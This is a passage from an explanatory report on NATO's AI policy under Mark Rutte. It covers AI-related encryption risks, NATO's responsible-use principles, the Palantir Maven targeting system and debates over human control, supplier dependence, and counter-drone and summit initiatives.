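That dependence looked riskier two months later, when the United States pressed its claim to Greenland, which is part of the Kingdom of Denmark. At the February 2026 press conference, a Bloomberg reporter asked Rutte how he would prevent another such crisis between Allies. He answered that democracies always have debates, that the alliance always finds a way forward and that he was "not worried about that". He may be right about the alliance, but his answer doesn't help a ministry decide which data to keep at home.

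### China, the Indo-Pacific and sabotage

Rutte's warnings about China cover much more than AI. In the December 2024 speech he said that China was expected to have more than 1,000 nuclear weapons by 2030, up from 200 in 2020. Citing "some sources", he added that it was acquiring high-end weapons five to six times faster than the United States. He gave these figures alongside his claim that China was challenging NATO's technological edge, but he offered no evidence about which side had the better AI or was using it more effectively.

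On 3 December 2025, Rutte called China's growth "a fundamental shift in the global balance", according to Al Bawaba's *NATO chief warns of 'more dangerous decade'* (2025). The direct concerns he raised were Chinese technology transfers to Russia and China's wider presence in strategic infrastructure, neither specific to AI.

Rutte has spoken about NATO's Indo-Pacific partners mostly in terms of the threats they share with NATO. In December 2024 he said that North Korea was getting missile and nuclear technology from Russia, and that the war in Ukraine therefore directly affected South Korea and Japan. In February 2026 he relayed an argument by Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, that Russia might keep NATO busy in Europe if there were an attack in the Indo-Pacific. He did not connect either point with AI, although as prime minister he had signed joint statements with South Korea on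 norms for the military use of AI.

When Rutte talks about sabotage and cyberattacks, he usually lists examples. In December 2024 he cited cyberattacks on Britain's National Health Service and Belgian ports, jamming of civil aviation in the Baltic region, and assassination attempts in Britain and Germany. He asked his audience never to talk about "hybrid" threats again, because it was "such a silly word" that did not cover what was happening. He used the word himself at Davos, where he presented new technology, including AI, as part of the defence against such attacks. He did not discuss how attackers might use AI.

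### Encryption and the human in the loop

On 7 December 2026, reporters in Brussels asked Rutte about a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The previous Wednesday, the agency had urged organisations to move immediately to new encryption technologies. It said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI laboratories posed a significant threat to the systems protecting sensitive information, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka ittifakın şifreleme sistemlerini beklenenden daha erken kırabilir* ("AI could break the alliance's encryption systems earlier than expected"), which drew on a Financial Times report. In the months before, OpenAI and Anthropic had used their most advanced models to solve major mathematical problems. Some scientists saw this as a danger to the algorithms that protect data and online communications, according to Onalert's *Ρούτε* (2026), a Greek report.

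Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding those factors from 3,233 takes longer. When the number has hundreds of digits, no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a useful time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could, so standards bodies have prepared "post-quantum" encryption based on other problems. AI adds a different danger because it might discover a shortcut that works on ordinary computers.

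Rutte made much the same point. He said people had thought that breaking encryption would require fully working quantum technology, and were now saying that it might happen earlier. In the remarks Anadolu quotes, he was passing on what others had said, though its headline presents this as his own prediction. He added that NATO had taken the threat extremely seriously even before the NSA's announcement. According to Onalert, he also said that AI is everywhere and decisive for NATO, and that the recent fears are another reason to keep a lead.

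The risk to NATO is considerable, because its 32 members use encrypted networks to run operations and share intelligence. The more data they move into shared clouds, as Rutte had urged the year before, the more they depend on that encryption. Being ahead in AI may help the Allies find a weakness before Russia or China does, but it does not protect messages that an adversary has already intercepted and stored, a practice the NSA also warned about. The direct remedy is to replace the vulnerable encryption. Henriques (2026), in *NATO leva "muito a sério" a ameaça que a IA representa*, reported that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had backed the NSA's call to do so as soon as possible. Rutte gave no timetable for NATO in any of these three accounts.

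The warning also complicates his case for staying ahead, because the advances that worried scientists came from two American companies, so in this case the leading side created the danger. Rutte could reply that others would have made the same discoveries eventually, and that NATO is better off learning of them from American laboratories than through a Russian attack. That is a good argument for finding flaws early, but it depends on the laboratories keeping the details secret until everyone has changed their systems.

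At the same meeting, he said that Russia was recruiting criminals for sabotage in NATO countries, that most attempts failed, and that no single measure would stop them. He did not mention AI when discussing the sabotage.

Rutte said that NATO always follows the principle of keeping a human involved, so that people retain control of the whole process. The Portuguese report refers to keeping the human in the "circuit", which suggests that he used the stock phrase "human in the loop". This principle limits how the Allies use their own AI, but does not stop an adversary from using AI to break their codes. It is also open to interpretation, and taken literally could require a person to approve every shot, which would rule out the automatic mode of the Dutch Goalkeeper gun. His own cabinet had accepted the looser standard of human control at the planning stage.

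Rutte did not explain which version he meant. Non-exhaustive searches of his speeches and press conferences up to December 2026 found no statement by him as Secretary General on autonomous weapons or on what NATO should do if an AI system acted against its operators' intentions.

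## What AI has NATO adopted under him, and what rules apply to it?

The best-documented AI system NATO has bought since Rutte took over is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data for military headquarters. Its use is subject to six principles that the Allies agreed in 2021, before his term, and each Ally largely checks its own compliance. NATO has also launched naval patrols, drone defences and innovation funds, but AI's role in these is smaller or harder to establish.

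### The rules he inherited

NATO's defence ministers adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. Rutte's third cabinet was then a caretaker government, so the Netherlands under him was among the countries that agreed to it. At its centre are the Principles of Responsible Use, which apply to every kind of military AI. According to the summary published by NATO, they require:

- Lawfulness: people develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law where these apply.
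- Responsibility and accountability: people apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and it is clear which humans are responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand a system well enough for its purpose and review its sources and procedures.
- Reliability: a system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life.
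- Governability: people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in software and data.

The Dutch tax service's risk-scoring model would have failed at least three of these: lawfulness, explainability and bias mitigation.

The principles are political commitments. Allies "commit to ensuring" that their AI follows them, but an Ally that breaks its word faces no penalty. Only the first principle restates duties that already bind states. Testing and certification can take place at NATO, in the member states or both. NATO also promises a risk or impact assessment before it deploys a system of its own. In 2022 defence ministers set up a review board to work on a certification standard, but the board cannot stop an Ally from fielding a system.

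The principles call for clear human responsibility and "appropriate human-machine interaction", but do not define "appropriate", and the published summary does not mention autonomous weapons. The principles therefore do not settle what Rutte meant in December 2026 by always keeping a human involved.

NATO issued a revised AI strategy at its Washington summit in July 2024, about a week after Rutte left office as prime minister and before he became Secretary General. It kept the six principles and added generative AI, which NATO's summary calls "vital" to use "as soon as possible" where applicable. It also covers adversaries' use of AI, including disinformation that could affect elections or demoralise troops. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the revision replaced brief suggestions about testing with much more detailed instructions, with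 a network of test centres across the alliance.

The reliability principle is hard to apply to generative AI. A program that only recognises ships has one well-defined use, and testers can count its mistakes. A general-purpose language model can translate an intercepted message, summarise a report and draft a plan of attack, and testers learn little about how well it plans from how well it translates. They would have to test each use separately, and start again when the supplier updates the model. The 2024 revision recognises that general-purpose models carry different risks, but it does not change the principle.

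Non-exhaustive searches found no later strategy, and *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, treats the existing one as current. However, the brief argues that the United States under President Trump has abandoned many of the concerns behind that strategy. The Pentagon's new AI strategy puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints. European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the US would follow the common principles. Since NATO leaves much of the checking to the country that develops a system, European governments may now have to do more of that checking themselves.

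### What Maven does

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys the alliance's information technology, completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025. It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists Maven's purposes as targeting, planning, combining intelligence, following events on the battlefield and speeding up decisions.

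A headquarters receives satellite images, radar tracks, intelligence reports and news of its own forces, often in separate systems. Suppose a satellite photographs a row of vehicles, a radar detects a signal nearby, and an intelligence report mentions an air-defence unit in the same town. Without a shared system, an officer has to search three databases and compare times and coordinates by hand. Maven can put all three pieces of evidence on one map. Image-recognition software can label the vehicles, and a language model can summarise the report. The officer still has to judge whether the evidence all concerns the same unit, and whether the software has mislabelled lorries as launchers.

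*NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and the joint command at Brunssum in the Netherlands were already using Maven by March 2026, and that the command in Norfolk, Virginia, was next. In May, during the exercise Steadfast Deterrence, staff used Maven to automate parts of the script and the simulated enemy's responses. It reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and received clearance for the classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. Military staff can build their own applications on it, and had made about 50 by mid-2026.

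The purchase took six months from the first outline of the requirement. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the London think tank RUSI, called that "insane by defence standards" in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), because military software usually takes years to arrive and is out of date by then. NATO saved time because the Allies agreed to buy from a single supplier without a competition. A spokesperson told Janes (2025) that nine member states were already using the software, so buying it quickly was safer than rushing an untested system into service.

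Rutte probably had little to do with starting NATO's purchase of Maven, although it looks like an example of the speed he had asked for at Davos. Counting back six months from 25 March 2025 puts the start in late September 2024, about a week before he took office. A NATO agency and the military headquarters ran the purchase, and the Allies approved it.

### How much do people still decide?

Officers decide what to do with Maven's output. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander at Norfolk, told Rozouvan that NATO was "at the foothills" of understanding what the software could do. He said NATO should use AI to improve decisions under clear constraints, which he did not list.

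Critics worry that officers will approve suggestions faster than they can check them. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which used its own version of Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Reports cited in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) credit Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had much longer to check each target, because several teams could have worked at once and planners had probably prepared many targets in advance. But analysts quoted by MyJoyOnline warned that the system leaves little time for "meaningful verification" and could lead to strikes on the wrong targets.

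Palantir's head for Europe, Louis Mosley, replied that a human always makes the final decision, then added, "That's the current set-up." The qualification matters because the technology allows less human involvement. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports, from conversations with the company, that parts of its platform can be automated so far that a person approves a target and the system handles the remaining steps between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer directing NATO's Maven team, has said that it is connecting a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. He did not say that NATO would automate the decision to fire.

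*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power centre, goes further than NATO policy. It argues that commanders, lawyers and politicians must become comfortable with "limited, and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in lethal force, because a war against an equally strong enemy would move too fast for the present procedures. This argument may hold for missile defence, where people already let machines fire. Attacks on ground targets are different, because civilians may be nearby and there is often no incoming missile to justify the hurry.

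### Could Washington switch it off?

The other main criticism is about dependence on an American supplier. It sharpened in October 2026, when Ukraine reported new restrictions on its use of Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones. US and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries.

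Mosley responded that Maven had "no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could turn it off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). David had made a similar point in June, writing that NATO owns its version and keeps its data on its own servers in its own data centres (quoted in Rozouvan, 2026, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*).

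These answers address the fear of a sudden shutdown well but are less convincing about the following years. Software needs security patches, updates and people who understand it, and NATO would have trouble getting these from anyone else if Palantir withdrew or Washington forbade the company to help. The more applications staff build on Maven, the more work NATO would lose if it stopped using the system.

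Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces. The head of Germany's cyber command said in April 2026 that it was "inconceivable" for a private company's employees to have access to the national military database. Mosley answered that customers can run the software without Palantir staff. France is developing a platform called Arcadia, which it wants ready for the field by mid-2027. A person familiar with Germany's plans told Reuters that the European products on the German shortlist would not match Palantir's but could do about 80% of what was needed within a year. The Netherlands uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

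NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, says he has yet to find another product that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven. Maven may be the best system available today, but an alliance that relies on it may still want a second one.

### Five per cent and 24 months

At the Hague summit in June 2025, the Allies agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035, but did not reserve any share for AI. At least 3.5% is for core defence, such as troops, weapons and military software. Up to 1.5% is for related spending, such as protecting infrastructure and networks, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry.

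Rutte had more influence on the spending target than on Maven. Before the summit, he proposed that governments spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence and 1.5% on related security by 2032. They accepted the split but moved the deadline to 2035. In July 2026 he said that total defence and security spending was already around 4% of GDP, according to NATO (2026).

At the same summit, Allies endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which they should generally take no more than 24 months to put a new technology into use. That is much faster than traditional procurement, but much slower than the two-week cycle that Rutte admired in Ukraine. Maven took about 21 months to go from the first requirement to full technical capability, even though it was an existing product and NATO held no competition. It is too early to judge the plan by its deadline, because even a technology identified on the day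 of the endorsement would not be due until June 2027. *Assessing Ankara* (Gisclon, 2026) reports that, in Ankara the following summer, experts and retired officials said they feared NATO's procurement was still too slow.

NATO has two main channels for bringing in start-ups, both older than Rutte's term. DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, gives young companies grants, advice and access to test centres. In 2026 it worked on military AI with the Maven team, which received 425 applications and selected ten prototypes to connect to the Maven system. This shows plenty of interest from companies, but not yet that the prototypes help headquarters staff.

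The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund of more than €1 billion, financed by 24 Allies, not including the United States. Its first investments, announced in June 2024, included Fractile, a British company designing chips to run AI models faster, and ARX Robotics, a German maker of uncrewed ground vehicles. Such investments often take a decade to succeed or fail, so a list of companies is little evidence of what the armed forces have gained.

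### Is there AI in the drone defences?

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down. The jets' missiles can cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than a million each, while many of the drones were decoys reportedly worth about $10,000. Shooting down a decoy with one $500,000 missile costs 50 times as much as the decoy, before counting the cost of flying the jet. Paying that makes sense to protect a city for one night, but not every night for a year. There is no good evidence that AI affected the outcome in Poland.

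Two days later Rutte and Grynkewich announced Eastern Sentry, a military operation that brought more aircraft and air defences to NATO's eastern flank. That autumn Poland and Romania began to introduce Merops, an American interceptor drone that can use AI to find its way to a target when the enemy jams its communications. Its reported price of about $15,000 brings the cost of shooting down a drone much closer to the cost of the drone itself. The other equipment in Eastern Sentry is largely conventional aircraft and ships, and for most of it the use of AI is assumed, not documented.

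Baltic Sentry, which Rutte announced in Helsinki in January 2025 after damage to undersea cables, uses frigates, patrol aircraft and a small fleet of naval drones. Naval drones don't necessarily use AI, since operators can steer them remotely. Task Force X, a project by NATO's transformation command, is a clearer example of AI use. It added uncrewed vessels to the Baltic patrols, and NATO presented AI as one of the tools for interpreting their data. NATO extended Task Force X to the Arctic in 2026. It will probably use similar software there, but the software may perform worse than in the Baltic because of ice and poor satellite coverage, so it would need new tests.

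The largest sum is for Drone Edge, which Rutte unveiled in Ankara on 7 July 2026. Allies plan to invest $40 billion in counter-drone systems over five years, set up a marketplace for them and train more operators. The announcement by NATO (2026) does not mention AI. Some of the money will almost certainly pay for it, because software that distinguishes drones from birds is useful to any air defence, but the full $40 billion is not a measure of AI spending. Rutte can present a joint plan and press governments to carry it out, but the Allies control their own budgets.

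### "Powerful AI models" in Ankara

At their meeting in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, NATO's heads of state and government declared that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models" (NATO, 2026). With a shared cloud, a Polish radar track could reach a Dutch ship without someone copying it from one network to another.

This is the leaders' whole statement on AI. They did not name any models, say what the models would do or mention the Principles of Responsible Use. The principles still apply because nobody has withdrawn them, but the leaders missed an easy chance to confirm them while the largest Ally was moving away from the spirit of the principles. Rutte could influence the agenda and the drafting, but he could not decide the wording himself.

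NATO had already started buying commercial cloud services. In November 2025 its communications agency signed a contract with Google Cloud for a system for an analysis and training centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. The system includes AI tools. It is cut off from the public internet, which protects it against many attacks and keeps the data under NATO's control, although the supplier is again American.

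In March 2026 OpenAI was considering a contract to provide AI on NATO's unclassified networks, Techzine reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had first said the deal would cover all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson corrected him. Searches up to December 2026 found no announcement of a contract, though they were not exhaustive.

The talks followed a dispute in Washington that shows how suppliers can set their own rules. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had failed to agree with the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US government then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon and said that it, too, ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. If NATO buys such models, the supplier's terms could be more specific than the alliance's own principles and could change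 without a vote by the Allies.

Access to the most capable models was also uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test, so European governments wanted it for their own cyber defence. In June 2026 the Trump administration's export controls barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most cyber-capable models, which led to their worldwide shutdown. The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days and just over a week before the leaders met in Ankara. Anthropic had meanwhile expanded a programme that gave access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

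Washington had a serious reason to be careful, because a spy who stole a Dutch ministry's password could use the ministry's model to find security flaws. But the shutdown also exposed a weakness that Palantir's promise about kill switches does not cover. A frontier model that runs only on its developer's computers can become unavailable overnight, however secure the Allies' own data centres are. Maven runs on NATO's servers, and NATO can choose models that run there too.

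Rutte can raise the problem with governments, but he cannot grant access to an American model, and NATO cannot adopt a common position on it if the United States objects. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, NATO's former head of cyber policy, predicted before the summit that the Allies would discuss the matter informally, because they avoid putting subjects on the formal agenda when they lack consensus.
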